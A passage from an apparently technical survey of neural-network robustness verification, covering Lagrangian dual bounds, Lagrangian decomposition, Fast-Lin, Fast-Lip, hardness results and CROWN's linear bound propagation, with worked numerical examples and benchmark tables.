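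In Wong and Kolter's derivation the variables could take any value, which forced the coefficient of each one to be zero. Here every variable has a finite range, so d(μ, λ) is finite for any real values of the multipliers, and they need no constraints.

L is a sum in which each term involves only one layer's ẑ or z, so the minimisation splits into small independent problems. With the convention μₖ = −c, these are:

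- for the input, minimise −(W₁ᵀμ₂)ᵀx over the region
- for each hidden layer's activations, minimise (λᵢ − Wᵢᵀμᵢ₊₁)ᵀzᵢ, by taking the lower end of the range where the coefficient is positive and the upper end where it is negative
- for each hidden neuron, minimise μẑ − λh(ẑ) over [ℓ, u]

The biases add the constant −Σ μᵢ₊₁ᵀbᵢ. The input region can be any bounded set over which a linear function is easy to minimise. Examples include the usual limit of ε per pixel, a limit on how many pixels may change, and discrete sets such as the spanning trees of a graph.

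### One neuron at a time

The activation function appears only in the third problem, which has a single variable. For an unstable ReLU, the minimum is the smallest of μℓ, 0 and (μ − λ)u. This is the same calculation as in the conjugate argument for Wong and Kolter's rule. For a stable neuron, the minimum is the smaller of the values at ℓ and u.

For the sigmoid, σ(ẑ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ẑ)), the minimum may also lie inside the interval, where the derivative vanishes. The derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ), so the condition is μ = λσ(1 − σ), a quadratic equation with the solutions

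σ = ½(1 ± √(1 − 4μ/λ)).

Real solutions strictly between 0 and 1 exist only if μ/λ is greater than 0 and at most ¼. Each solution σ gives ẑ = log(σ/(1 − σ)). (The paper's final formula omits this logarithm, although the derivation includes it.) The algorithm compares the values at those ẑ that lie inside [ℓ, u] with the values at the two ends. For example, with λ = 1, μ = 0.16 and the interval [−3, 3], the solutions are σ = 0.2 and σ = 0.8, which give ẑ ≈ −1.39 and ẑ ≈ 1.39. The minimum is about −0.58, at ẑ ≈ 1.39, compared with about −0.53 and −0.47 at the ends.

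Tanh works the same way. Max-pooling, which outputs the largest of several values, requires a binary search. For other functions, Dvijotham and colleagues cut the interval into pieces and bound μẑ and −λh(ẑ) separately on each. Small enough pieces make the bound as tight as desired.

### Searching for the best multipliers

The dual function d(μ, λ) is a valid bound for every choice of multipliers, and finding the best choice is a convex optimisation problem (Theorem 1 in the paper). The bound is valid by weak duality, as before. The problem is convex because L is linear in the multipliers for fixed x, ẑ and z, and d is the minimum of L over those variables. A minimum of linear functions is concave, so every local maximum of d is a global maximum.

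The dual function has kinks, where the minimising values jump from one point to another and no gradient exists. At a kink, a subgradient method uses the slope of any of the linear functions that attain the minimum. Reading the slopes off L gives the mismatch ẑᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁zᵢ₋₁ − bᵢ₋₁ for μᵢ and zᵢ − h(ẑᵢ) for λᵢ, both evaluated at the minimising values. Each iteration solves the small problems, measures the mismatches between their solutions, and changes the multipliers in proportion. *Learning to Optimize by Differentiable Programming* (2026) still uses this dual as a case study for such methods.

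In the small example with f = z₁ − z₂, take λ = (−1, 1), which cancels the terms in z₁ and z₂. What remains to minimise is

μ₁ẑ₁ + max(ẑ₁, 0) + μ₂ẑ₂ − max(ẑ₂, 0) − μ₁ − (μ₁ + μ₂)x₁ − (μ₁ − μ₂)x₂.

With μ = (0, 0), the first neuron contributes 0 and the second −2, which gives the interval bound. The minimum occurs at ẑ₂ = 2, with any ẑ₁ ≤ 0 and any input. Suppose we take ẑ₁ = 0 and x = (0, 0). The network would compute ẑ = (1, 0) from that input, so the mismatches are −1 and 2. A step of size ¼ moves μ to (−¼, ½), and a second step of the same size can reach (−½, ½).

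| μ | First neuron | Second neuron | Bias | Input | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| (−¼, ½) | 0 | −1 | +0.25 | −1 | −1.75 |
| (−½, ½) | 0 | −1 | +0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |

The last value is the LP minimum. Reaching it in two steps took some luck, because at μ = (−¼, ½) the second neuron reaches its minimum at both ẑ₂ = 2 and ẑ₂ = −2, and choosing −2 would have produced a bound of −3.5 at the next step. A subgradient step can make the bound worse, but every bound along the way is valid, so the user can keep the best one.

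Wong and Kolter's backward pass produces the vector ν = (−¾, ½). Evaluating the same function at μ = ν gives −1.75, their answer for f.

The search cannot get beyond −1.5. By Theorem 2, this dual is equivalent to the dual of Ehlers's LP for ReLU networks, even though its derivation does not use the triangle relaxation. The two are equivalent because μẑ − λz is linear in (ẑ, z), so it takes its minimum over a triangle at a corner, and all three corners of the relaxation lie on the ReLU's graph. Minimising over the graph therefore gives the same number as minimising over the whole triangle. Salman and colleagues later proved a similar equivalence for other activation functions.

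Dvijotham and colleagues compute initial bounds ℓ and u with interval arithmetic. They can then tighten these bounds by applying their method to each hidden neuron in turn, stopping early if time is short.

For one narrow class of networks, Dvijotham and colleagues could say in advance how accurate the computed worst case would be. These networks have a single hidden layer and a smooth activation function, and the input region is a Euclidean ball. If the ball's radius ε is below a threshold set by the weights, a simple gradient-like iteration converges to the exact worst case. For a larger ε, they replace the network with a quadratic approximation that can be optimised exactly, and the error is at most a constant times ε³. They acknowledge that these assumptions exclude most practical situations.

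### The objection to the backward network

Dvijotham and colleagues criticise Wong and Kolter for giving up convexity. The dual of the LP is a convex problem with constraints, and using the backward network to eliminate the constraints makes it non-convex. If a path through the backward network crosses two unstable neurons where ν̂ is negative, their slopes α are multiplied together, and a product of two free variables is neither convex nor concave. A search over α might therefore stop at suboptimal values. The Lagrangian dual contains no products of multipliers from different layers.

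The point is correct, but it doesn't affect the bound Wong and Kolter used, because they kept α fixed. Non-convexity matters only when improving α, and later researchers did that by gradient ascent anyway.

### Tests on networks not trained for verification

Because of Theorem 2, experiments on ReLU networks would largely have repeated measurements of Ehlers's LP, so Dvijotham and colleagues concentrated on tanh and sigmoid networks. Each query paired one test image with one rival class and had a time limit of 300 seconds. They compared their method with a bound by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang based on semidefinite programming, an extension of linear programming in which the unknown is a matrix. That bound applies only to networks with a single hidden layer.

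For changes of up to about 2 of the 255 brightness levels, the dual bounds on the error rate nearly matched the rate an attack achieved. The semidefinite method gave a non-trivial bound only for the smallest network, which had 20 hidden units.

They also verified adversarially trained networks, whose training set includes inputs found by an attack. For one of these, they obtained what they believed to be the first non-trivial verified bound on CIFAR-10. They called that model's quality "rather poor" but offered the result as a sign that the approach could scale. They conceded that on MNIST the methods of Wong and Kolter and of Raghunathan and colleagues did better at larger perturbations, such as 26 brightness levels, but only on networks trained to minimise the verification bound.

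Other tests used the freedom to choose which property to verify. One network predicted from a software repository's daily activity whether it would pass 40 commits within 250 days. The test examined how often the prediction could flip if an attacker altered the input features by up to 3% each day. The dual bound shows which predictions are reachable on each day, and dynamic programming then gives the largest possible number of flips. Another test bounded the error in the sum of two handwritten digits when the attacker could divide a fixed budget between the two images.

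Dvijotham and colleagues claimed fairly tight bounds "for any network and any training procedure", which goes further than the evidence. Two months later, several of the same researchers reported that they could not get non-trivial verified bounds for adversarially trained convolutional networks, so they had to use smaller fully connected networks instead, trained with an extra penalty on large weights.

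Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) raised a different objection in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, which introduced the later method CROWN. Their method places each activation function between two straight lines and computes a bound in one backward pass. They grant that the Lagrangian approach handles general activations but write that it "trades off the quality of robustness bound with scalability". They don't elaborate, and their table of competing methods leaves it out.

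De Palma and colleagues later compared the Lagrangian dual with CROWN on ReLU networks. With the same ℓ and u, the dual converges to bounds at least as tight as CROWN's, but the dual solvers in their tests took about a thousand times as long. They also proved that, for ReLU networks, one backward pass is enough to find multipliers that reproduce CROWN's bound exactly, so a search that starts from those multipliers can only improve on CROWN.

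### Training a second network to choose the multipliers

Several minutes per query is far too slow for training. In *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018) predicted the multipliers instead of searching for them. They trained two networks together, a predictor that classifies the image and a verifier that computes the multipliers from the predictor's activations and the correct label. The training loss combines the classification loss with a penalty based on the dual bound. Reducing this loss improves the verifier's multipliers and makes the predictor easier to verify.

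This is sound because any multipliers give a valid bound, so a badly trained verifier can make the certificate loose but not false. Dvijotham and colleagues argue that the same approach would not work with Wong and Kolter's dual, because its variables must satisfy constraints that a network's approximate output would violate. That is true of the full set of multipliers, but each α only has to lie between 0 and 1, which is easy to enforce.

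Using convolutional networks comparable to Wong and Kolter's, they obtained the following error rates. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

| Data and ε | Method | Test error | Error under PGD | Robust error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Wong and Kolter | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | predictor-verifier | 1.20% | 2.87% | 4.44% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | Wong and Kolter | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |
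| SVHN, 0.01 | predictor-verifier | 16.59% | 33.14% | 37.56% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | adversarial training | 39.00% | 68.08% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | predictor-verifier | 51.36% | 67.28% | 73.33% |

Training on MNIST took 20 minutes, and six minutes were enough to match the result Wong and Kolter had reached in five hours. Allowing for the faster GPU, Dvijotham and colleagues estimated a speed-up of roughly 25 times.

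The learned verifier deserves only part of the credit. As a control, they trained networks with a "constant" verifier that always outputs zeros, which reduces the dual bound to interval arithmetic. With all the weight in the loss on the bound, the results were:

| Robust error bound | Constant verifier | Best learned verifier |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 5.00% | 4.44% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 45.92% | 41.52% |
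| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | 72.21% | 70.79% |

On MNIST, training with plain interval bounds already gave a better guarantee than Wong and Kolter's method, although interval arithmetic usually gives the loosest bounds on a trained network.

### Lagrangian decomposition

Dvijotham and Pushmeet Kohli, who both worked on the 2018 dual, later joined a group at Oxford to speed up the search. In *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020) split the problem into larger pieces. They start from the convex relaxation and keep each activation layer together with the linear layer that follows it. Neighbouring pieces share a vector of pre-activations, so each piece gets its own copy, ẑ_A in one and ẑ_B in the next, and a multiplier ρ penalises any difference between the two. Each piece is still easy to solve for ReLUs, because it only requires comparing the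 three corners of each triangle.

This leaves one vector of multipliers per hidden layer instead of two. Bunel and colleagues proved that setting ρ = μ gives a bound at least as tight as d(μ, λ) for any λ. De Palma and colleagues added that the two bounds are equal when λᵢ = Wᵢᵀμᵢ₊₁, the same rule that links the layers in Wong and Kolter's dual. The choice λ = (−1, 1) in the example follows this rule. With μ still at (−½, ½) but λ = (0, 0), the bound would drop from −1.5 to −5. Decomposition removes the need to search for good values of λ, as the older method does. Both methods have the same best attainable bound, the LP minimum.

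Bunel and colleagues tried two ways of optimising ρ. The first is a subgradient method like the earlier one. The second, a proximal method, adds a quadratic penalty on the difference between the copies, which lets them calculate the best step size instead of guessing it. Both consist of operations like a network's forward and backward passes, so a GPU can bound hundreds of cases at once.

They used these solvers inside branch and bound on three CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of one hour per property. Average times in seconds, with the share of properties left undecided in brackets, were:

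| Bounding method | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi, solving each LP exactly | 1,589 (10.6%) | 2,912 (50.7%) | 3,007 (54.0%) |
| Dual of Dvijotham and colleagues | 427 (6.5%) | 1,049 (20.0%) | 509 (9.6%) |
| Decomposition, subgradient | 377 (5.8%) | 920 (18.0%) | 390 (7.2%) |
| Decomposition, proximal | 369 (5.8%) | 891 (18.0%) | 385 (6.8%) |

Most of the gain comes from replacing Gurobi with any of the dual solvers, partly because Gurobi ran on a single CPU core and the others ran on a GPU. Decomposition with the proximal solver saves another 14% to 24% over the 2018 dual. When De Palma and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2021 with Gurobi running in parallel on six cores, the dual solvers were still faster. The proximal solver's advantage over the 2018 dual was about 20% on the wide and deep networks and almost zero on the base network.

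The 2021 tests also included branch and bound using only the better of CROWN's and Wong and Kolter's one-pass bounds. This version examined far more cases per second than the proximal solver but left 53% to 84% of the properties undecided after an hour. The proximal solver, whose tighter bounds took more computation, left 3% to 20% undecided.

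## Fast-Lin: linear bounds derived without duality

A one-pass bound can be derived without a dual problem. In April 2018, a month after the Lagrangian dual appeared, Weng and colleagues published Fast-Lin, which uses only inequalities between straight lines. To measure how robust an existing network is, they looked for the largest ε at which they could prove that the prediction would not change. Wong and Kolter had instead fixed ε in advance and asked whether the prediction could change. The certified radius that Fast-Lin finds is a lower limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and any successful attack gives an upper limit.

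Researchers already had two quick ways to estimate that distance. One multiplies the norms of all the weight matrices to limit how fast the output can change. The resulting radius is valid but nearly useless for deep networks. On a three-layer digit classifier that attacks fooled with changes of about 0.15 per pixel, the radius was 0.00007. The other, a score called CLEVER by some of the same researchers, estimates the rate of change by sampling, so it carries no guarantee. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) reports that the CLEVER score is often larger than the distance to a known adversarial example, which a true lower limit cannot be.

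### Two parallel lines for each neuron

The upper edge of the triangle relaxation is a line of slope u/(u − ℓ). Fast-Lin uses this line as the upper bound on an unstable ReLU, and shifts it down until it passes through the origin to get the lower bound:

u/(u − ℓ) · ẑ ≤ max(ẑ, 0) ≤ u/(u − ℓ) · (ẑ − ℓ)

The lower line is valid because its slope is between 0 and 1, so it lies below ẑ when ẑ is positive and below zero when ẑ is negative. Between ℓ and u, the two lines enclose a parallelogram of area |ℓ|·u, twice that of the triangle.

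Take a network with one hidden layer, whose output is a weighted sum of activations plus a bias. For a lower bound on the output, replace each unstable activation with its lower line if its outgoing weight w is positive, and with its upper line if w is negative. Neurons that are always on keep their exact value ẑ, and those that are always off drop out. Write d for the slope, which is 1 for an "on" neuron, 0 for an "off" neuron and u/(u − ℓ) for an unstable one. Collecting terms gives

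output ≥ Σ w·d·ẑ − Σ w·d·ℓ + b,

where the first sum runs over all the neurons and the second only over unstable neurons with negative weights. For an upper bound, the second sum runs over unstable neurons with positive weights instead, and everything else stays the same. Each ẑ is a linear function of the input, so both bounds are too.

In the small example the slopes are ¾ and ½. For f = z₁ − z₂, the lower line for z₁ and the upper line for z₂ give

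f ≥ ¾(x₁ + x₂ + 1) − ½(x₁ − x₂ + 2) = ¼x₁ + (5/4)x₂ − ¼.

With both inputs between −1 and 1, the right-hand side is smallest at (−1, −1), where it equals −1.75. For g = z₁ − 2z₂ the same substitution gives −¼x₁ + (7/4)x₂ − 5/4, whose minimum is −3.25. Wong and Kolter's backward pass produces the same two numbers.

### Substituting through many layers

In a deeper network, the substitution starts at the last hidden layer and leaves a linear function of ẑₖ₋₁. Because ẑₖ₋₁ = Wₖ₋₂zₖ₋₂ + bₖ₋₂, this is also a linear function of the previous layer's activations, zₖ₋₂. The expression has the same form as before, with new weights and a new bias, so the step can be repeated to remove one layer at a time until only the input remains.

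Weng and colleagues keep track of the substitutions with four kinds of matrix. In the notation used so far, they are:

- Dᵢ, a diagonal matrix with the slopes d of the neurons in layer i
- Aᵢ, the accumulated weights on ẑᵢ, which start as Aₖ₋₁ = Wₖ₋₁Dₖ₋₁ and continue as Aᵢ = Aᵢ₊₁WᵢDᵢ, ending with A₁ = A₂W₁
- Hᵢ, which has the value ℓ for each unstable neuron whose entry in Aᵢ is negative, and 0 elsewhere
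- Tᵢ, which has the value ℓ for each unstable neuron whose entry in Aᵢ is positive, and 0 elsewhere

The bounds on an output are then

lower: A₁x + bₖ₋₁ + Σ Aᵢ(bᵢ₋₁ − Hᵢ)

upper: A₁x + bₖ₋₁ + Σ Aᵢ(bᵢ₋₁ − Tᵢ),

with the sums running over the hidden layers. Each output has its own row in Aᵢ and its own column in Hᵢ and Tᵢ. For f in the example, A₂ = (¾, −½), b₁ = (1, 0) and H₂ = (0, −2), so the constant in the lower bound is ¾·1 − ½·2 = −¼, as before. With T₂ = (−1, 0) the constant in the upper bound is 1.5. This gives f ≤ 3, which is the true maximum.

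Because the two lines at each neuron are parallel, both bounds use the same matrices Aᵢ. Weng and colleagues chose equal slopes for this reason, and CROWN later allowed unequal slopes to get tighter bounds.

### From a linear function to a number

What remains is to minimise a linear function over the input region, and for a ball in any ℓp norm with p ≥ 1 this has an exact formula. Write the input as x = x₀ + εy, where y has norm at most 1. The lower bound changes by ε·A₁y. By definition, the largest value that A₁y can take is the dual norm of A₁, which is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The ball is symmetric, so the smallest value is the negative of this, and the minimum of A₁x is

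A₁x₀ − ε‖A₁‖q.

If each pixel can change by up to ε (p = ∞), the second term is the same ℓ₁ term as in Wong and Kolter's J. If the Euclidean distance is limited (p = 2), the term is proportional to the Euclidean length of A₁. If the total change is limited (p = 1), an attacker does best by changing only the pixel with the largest coefficient.

The norm also affects the bounds on the hidden neurons. For f in the example, with a ball of radius 1 around (0, 0), the results are:

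| Norm | Linear lower bound on f | Its minimum | True minimum of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.25x₁ + 1.25x₂ − 0.25 | −1.75 | −1 |
| ℓ₂ | 0.35x₁ + 1.35x₂ + 0.15 | −1.25 | −1 |
| ℓ₁ | 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the ℓ₁ ball the first neuron is always on, and the bound is exact.

An LP solver cannot handle an input constrained to a Euclidean ball, because that constraint is quadratic. The problem then needs a different and usually slower kind of solver.

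### Layer order and binary search

The matrices Dᵢ, Hᵢ and Tᵢ depend on the bounds ℓ and u for every hidden neuron. Like Wong and Kolter's algorithm, Fast-Lin computes these bounds one layer at a time from the input onwards, treating each layer as the output and extending the matrix products saved from earlier layers. The number of products therefore grows with the square of the depth, and each takes about as much computation as a matrix product in an ordinary forward pass.

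Fast-Lin also bounds the difference between the correct class's score and another class's score as a single output. Bounding the two scores separately would ignore that they depend on the same hidden neurons.

Changing ε also changes ℓ, u and all the slopes, so no formula gives the largest ε with a positive bound. Fast-Lin finds it by binary search, with at most 15 steps in the experiments. A positive bound certifies the ε it was computed for, so stopping early can only make the reported radius smaller than necessary.

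Suppose f is the lead of the correct class at x₀ = (0, 0), where it equals 1. At ε = 1 the bound is −1.75, so the search tries smaller values:

| ε | Bound on f | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.75 | decrease |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | decrease |
| 0.25 | +0.25 | increase |
| 0.375 | −0.125 | decrease |
| 0.3125 | +0.0625 | increase |

For ε up to ½, the first neuron is always on and the bound is 1 − 3ε, so the search converges to a certified radius of ⅓. The true distance is ½, since f first reaches zero at points such as (0, −½). Solving the LP would give the same certified radius, because its minimum is also 1 − 3ε.

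### Measurements

Weng and colleagues tested fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, running every method on a single CPU core. They averaged each result over 100 test images that the network classified correctly. The figures here are for a randomly chosen rival class and changes of up to ε per pixel. The notation m×[n] means an m-layer network with n neurons in each hidden layer.

Only the smallest networks allowed a comparison with the exact distance, which they computed with Reluplex:

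| Network | Fast-Lin | LP, also solved for hidden neurons | Exact distance | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×[20] | 0.0309 (3 ms) | 0.0319 (1.9 s) | 0.0777 (38 s) | 0.0806 |
| 3×[20] | 0.0229 (6 ms) | 0.0246 (7.2 s) | 0.0682 (11.6 hours) | 0.0811 |

Fast-Lin's radius is too small by a factor of 2.5 to 3, but solving every LP exactly barely increases it. Solving the LPs helps more in the Euclidean norm. On the 2×[20] network, they certify a radius of 0.918, compared with 0.628 for Fast-Lin, while the attack distance is 1.196.

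For larger networks, Weng and colleagues used a faster LP baseline, which takes the hidden neurons' bounds from Fast-Lin and solves an LP only at the output. Even this became computationally infeasible at four layers of 1,024 neurons.

| Network | Fast-Lin | LP at the output | Attack | Attack ÷ Fast-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 2×[1024] | 0.0308 (156 ms) | 0.0339 (20.8 s) | 0.129 | 4 |
| MNIST 3×[1024] | 0.0222 (1.1 s) | 0.0243 (52.7 s) | 0.148 | 7 |
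| MNIST 4×[1024] | 0.0082 (2.3 s) | – | 0.130 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10 5×[2048] | 0.0017 (26 s) | – | 0.0235 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 6×[2048] | 0.0009 (37 s) | – | 0.0187 | 21 |
| CIFAR-10 7×[1024] | 0.0013 (11 s) | – | 0.0218 | 16 |

On the 2×[1024] network, Fast-Lin certifies a radius 9% smaller than the LP's and runs 133 times as fast. The last column is less encouraging, because the certified radius falls by almost three quarters between two layers and four, although the MNIST networks are about equally hard to attack at every depth. Part of the gap between the certified radius and the attack distance could come from the attack, since a better one might find closer adversarial examples. On the small networks, though, the attack came within 4% and 19% of the exact distance, so most of the gap there was due to the loose bound. Tjeng and colleagues later computed exact distances for the same two small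 networks and also found a wider gap on the deeper one. The Fast-Lin paper's abstract reports bounds within a factor of two to three of the exact distance, but that result comes only from networks with 20 neurons per layer.

Weng and colleagues also used Fast-Lin to compare defences. On the 3×[1024] network, the certified radius rose from 0.022 to 0.038 with defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's softened outputs, and to 0.173 with adversarial training at ε = 0.3. They took this as evidence that adversarial training works. It probably does, but a certified radius can also grow because the network has become easier to bound, and we can't tell from these figures how much each effect contributed.

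### Fast-Lip

The same paper contains a second method, Fast-Lip, which bounds how fast the lead can shrink. If the lead at x₀ is f(x₀) and falls by at most L per unit of distance anywhere within ε, then no input closer than the smaller of f(x₀)/L and ε can change the prediction. L is a local Lipschitz constant, and for a ReLU network it is the largest norm of the gradient in the region. The gradient is a product of the weight matrices, with a factor of 0 for each neuron that is off and 1 for each that is on. Fast-Lip uses Fast-Lin's ℓ and u to find the neurons whose state is fixed, lets each of the others be 0 or 1, and computes the worst case for each component of the gradient separately, layer by layer. In the example, the two components of f's gradient can reach 1 and 2 in absolute value, so L ≤ 3 and the certified radius is again ⅓. The true L is 2, because the two components never reach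 these values together. Fast-Lip did best on shallow networks in the ℓ₁ norm, where it certified a radius of 5.10 on the 2×[1024] network, compared with 3.88 for Fast-Lin and 4.47 for the LP. On deep networks its bounds were far too loose. For the seven-layer network, in the ℓ∞ norm, its radius was 0.00008, about a seventeenth of Fast-Lin's.

*RecurJac* (2018) improved on Fast-Lip's Lipschitz bounds, reporting constants that are sometimes orders of magnitude smaller when the region is small. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) showed that RecurJac is essentially a special case of linear bound propagation, applied to the gradient with horizontal lines, and that sloped lines give tighter bounds.

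### The inapproximability theorem

Fast-Lin gives no guarantee of how close its radius is to the true distance. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an approximation factor better than roughly ln n for the ℓ₁ distance on every network of n neurons.

The proof encodes set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets from a given list that together contain all n elements. The network has one input per set, and x₀ has all inputs at zero. Raising an input almost to 1 counts as choosing its set, and smaller changes have no useful effect. A neuron for each element takes the maximum over the sets that contain it, and the output takes the minimum over all elements, so the output becomes positive only when the chosen sets cover everything. In the ℓ₁ norm, each chosen set adds about 1 to the distance from x₀, so the distance to the nearest adversarial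 example is roughly the size of the smallest cover. Earlier work had shown that set cover is hard to approximate to within this logarithmic factor. The proof's counting is slightly loose because n is the number of elements, and the network also needs neurons for the sets and for the maxima and minima. Measured in neurons, the constant in front of the logarithm may be smaller than 1, but the factor still grows logarithmically.

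The theorem does not cover the ℓ∞ norm, which most experiments in this field use, and it concerns specially constructed networks. It therefore doesn't explain why Fast-Lin's radius on a trained four-layer network is 16 times smaller than the attack's. It also doesn't show that Fast-Lin achieves a logarithmic factor.

Stronger results are known for the size of the output than for the distance. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that it is NP-hard to approximate a network's maximum output over a region described by linear inequalities to within any multiplicative factor, even with one hidden layer. Any such approximation would show whether the maximum is positive, which is already hard to decide. Having few inputs helps only to a limited extent. Under a standard assumption about the difficulty of 3-SAT,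 the running time must grow roughly like the size of the network raised to a power proportional to the number of inputs, which is about the time needed to list all the network's linear pieces. They also prove that approximating the Lipschitz constant to within any factor is hard for networks with two hidden layers.

Such constructions can remain hard to verify exactly when a little random noise is added to the weights. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no exact verifier has polynomial expected running time on every starting network, even when every weight and bias receives Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹. In Soltanalian's construction, the margin between "safe" and "unsafe" and the total effect of the noise both grow in proportion to the size of the network,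 so a small enough fixed noise level almost never changes the answer. An adversary still chooses the starting networks, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

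## CROWN: separate upper and lower lines for any activation function

Fast-Lin works only for ReLUs, and the two lines it puts around an unstable neuron must be parallel. At the end of 2018, Zhang and colleagues, four of whom had worked on Fast-Lin, removed both restrictions. Their method, CROWN, accepts any pair of lines that encloses the activation function between ℓ and u. This gave larger certified radii on ReLU networks and extended the method to tanh, sigmoid and arctan. It also left open which lines to use, and a rule that looks sensible for a single neuron can make the final bound worse.

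### The backward recursion

For each hidden neuron with activation function h, CROWN needs four numbers that satisfy

αẑ + β ≤ h(ẑ) ≤ γẑ + δ for every ẑ between ℓ and u.

For an unstable ReLU, β is 0 and the upper line is the upper edge of the triangle, so γ = u/(u − ℓ) and δ = −uℓ/(u − ℓ). For a stable ReLU, both lines coincide with the function.

To find a lower bound on cᵀẑₖ, CROWN substitutes backwards from the output, as Fast-Lin does. It multiplies the row vector cᵀ by the last weight matrix, then picks each neuron's lower line if the resulting weight is positive or zero and its upper line if the weight is negative. In Fast-Lin this choice affects only the intercept, but in CROWN it also sets the slope that multiplies the weight. CROWN adds the weighted intercepts to a running constant, multiplies the new weights by the previous weight matrix, and repeats until only the input is left.

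```
a ← cᵀWₖ₋₁                     weights on the last hidden layer
r ← cᵀbₖ₋₁                     running constant
for i = k−1 down to 2:
    for each neuron j in layer i:
        if a[j] ≥ 0:           use the lower line
            r ← r + a[j]·β[j]
            a[j] ← a[j]·α[j]
        else:                  use the upper line
            r ← r + a[j]·δ[j]
            a[j] ← a[j]·γ[j]
    r ← r + a·bᵢ₋₁
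    a ← a·Wᵢ₋₁
return a·x₀ − ε‖a‖q + r
```

The last line minimises a linear function over a ball, using the same dual-norm formula as Fast-Lin. For an upper bound, CROWN swaps the upper and lower lines and adds the norm term instead of subtracting it.

Take g = z₁ − 2z₂ from the small example, with α = 1 at both neurons. The weights on the hidden layer are (1, −2). The first neuron's weight is positive, so its lower line keeps the weight at 1 and adds nothing to the constant. The second neuron's weight is negative, so its upper line, ½ẑ₂ + 1, changes the weight to −1 and adds −2 to the constant. The first neuron's bias then adds 1, making the constant −1. Multiplying (1, −1) by the first weight matrix gives (0, 2), so the linear bound is 2x₂ − 1 and its minimum is −3.

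The same backward pass works for networks whose layers do not form a simple chain. With a skip connection, one layer feeds several later ones, and its weights are the sum of what those layers pass back. LeCates and Wu's software, described in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026), processes each layer only after all the layers it feeds, and sends each constant along only one path so that it is not counted twice.

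### What the bounds cost

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a successor of CROWN, describes the running time of a single backward pass as close to that of an ordinary gradient computation.

That comparison assumes ℓ and u are already known for every hidden neuron. Like Fast-Lin, CROWN computes them one layer at a time, starting from the input. To bound all the neurons of a layer at once, it replaces the row vector cᵀ with an identity matrix, which has one row per neuron. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) writes out the algorithm in this matrix form.

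Most of CROWN's computation is matrix multiplication. In a network of m layers with n neurons each, including the output layer, each step back through a layer multiplies two n × n matrices, which takes about n³ multiplications. Choosing the lines and adding up the intercepts takes only about n². Bounding layer k requires k − 1 matrix products, which sums to m(m − 1)/2 over all the layers. The lower and upper bounds need separate matrices, so the total is about m(m − 1)n³ multiplications, or O(m²n³).

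Running the network on one input takes about mn² multiplications, so computing the full set of bounds takes as much work as (m − 1)n runs. For four layers of 1,024 neurons, that is about 3,000 runs, half of them for the 1,024 outputs. If only one output needs bounds, the final pass handles a single row, and the total falls to about 1,500 runs, nearly all for the hidden neurons.

Fast-Lin's computation time grows at the same rate as CROWN's, but its lower and upper bounds can share matrices because its lines are parallel, while CROWN's cannot. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2020) points out that unequal slopes also prevent CROWN from reusing one layer's products of slopes and weights to bound the next, so each layer needs its own backward pass. Fast-Lin gives each neuron one slope, fixed once ℓ and u are known, whereas CROWN's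 slope depends on the sign of the neuron's weight, which can differ from one output to the next.

Some of these passes are unnecessary. LeCates and Wu's program, Luna, runs interval arithmetic first, then uses backward passes only for the neurons that are still unstable, much as Tjeng and colleagues did with linear programs.

### The adaptive rule for ReLUs

For an unstable ReLU, any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line. Zhang and colleagues chose the slope that leaves the smallest area between the line and the function. To the left of zero, the line αẑ runs below the flat part of the ReLU and encloses a triangle of area ½αℓ². To the right, it runs below the line z = ẑ and encloses a triangle of area ½(1 − α)u². The total is

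½(αℓ² + (1 − α)u²),

which is linear in α, so its minimum lies at one of the two ends. The rule is therefore:

α = 1 if u ≥ |ℓ|,  α = 0 if u < |ℓ|

In effect, CROWN's lower line treats a neuron as on if most of its range is positive and as off if most is negative. Zhang and colleagues call this rule adaptive because the line's slope depends on each neuron's range.

With Fast-Lin's slope, u/(u − ℓ), the area between the function and its lower line is ½|ℓ|u. The adaptive rule reduces this to half the square of the smaller of |ℓ| and u. The reduction is large for lopsided ranges and disappears when |ℓ| = u. The first neuron in the example has the range [−1, 3], and its area falls from 1.5 to 0.5. The second has the range [−2, 2], where every slope leaves an area of 2, so the rule's choice of α = 1 only breaks a tie.

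### Why a smaller area can give a worse bound

In the example, the adaptive rule improves the bound on g from −3.25 to −3, the exact minimum. It also worsens the bound on f = z₁ − z₂ from −1.75 to −2, which is no better than interval arithmetic. Both lower bounds use the second neuron's upper line, which is the same in Fast-Lin and CROWN, so only the slope at the first neuron matters:

| Slope α at the first neuron | Area below the ReLU | Bound on f | Bound on g |
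|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | −2 | −4 |
| ½ | 2.5 | −1.5 | −3.5 |
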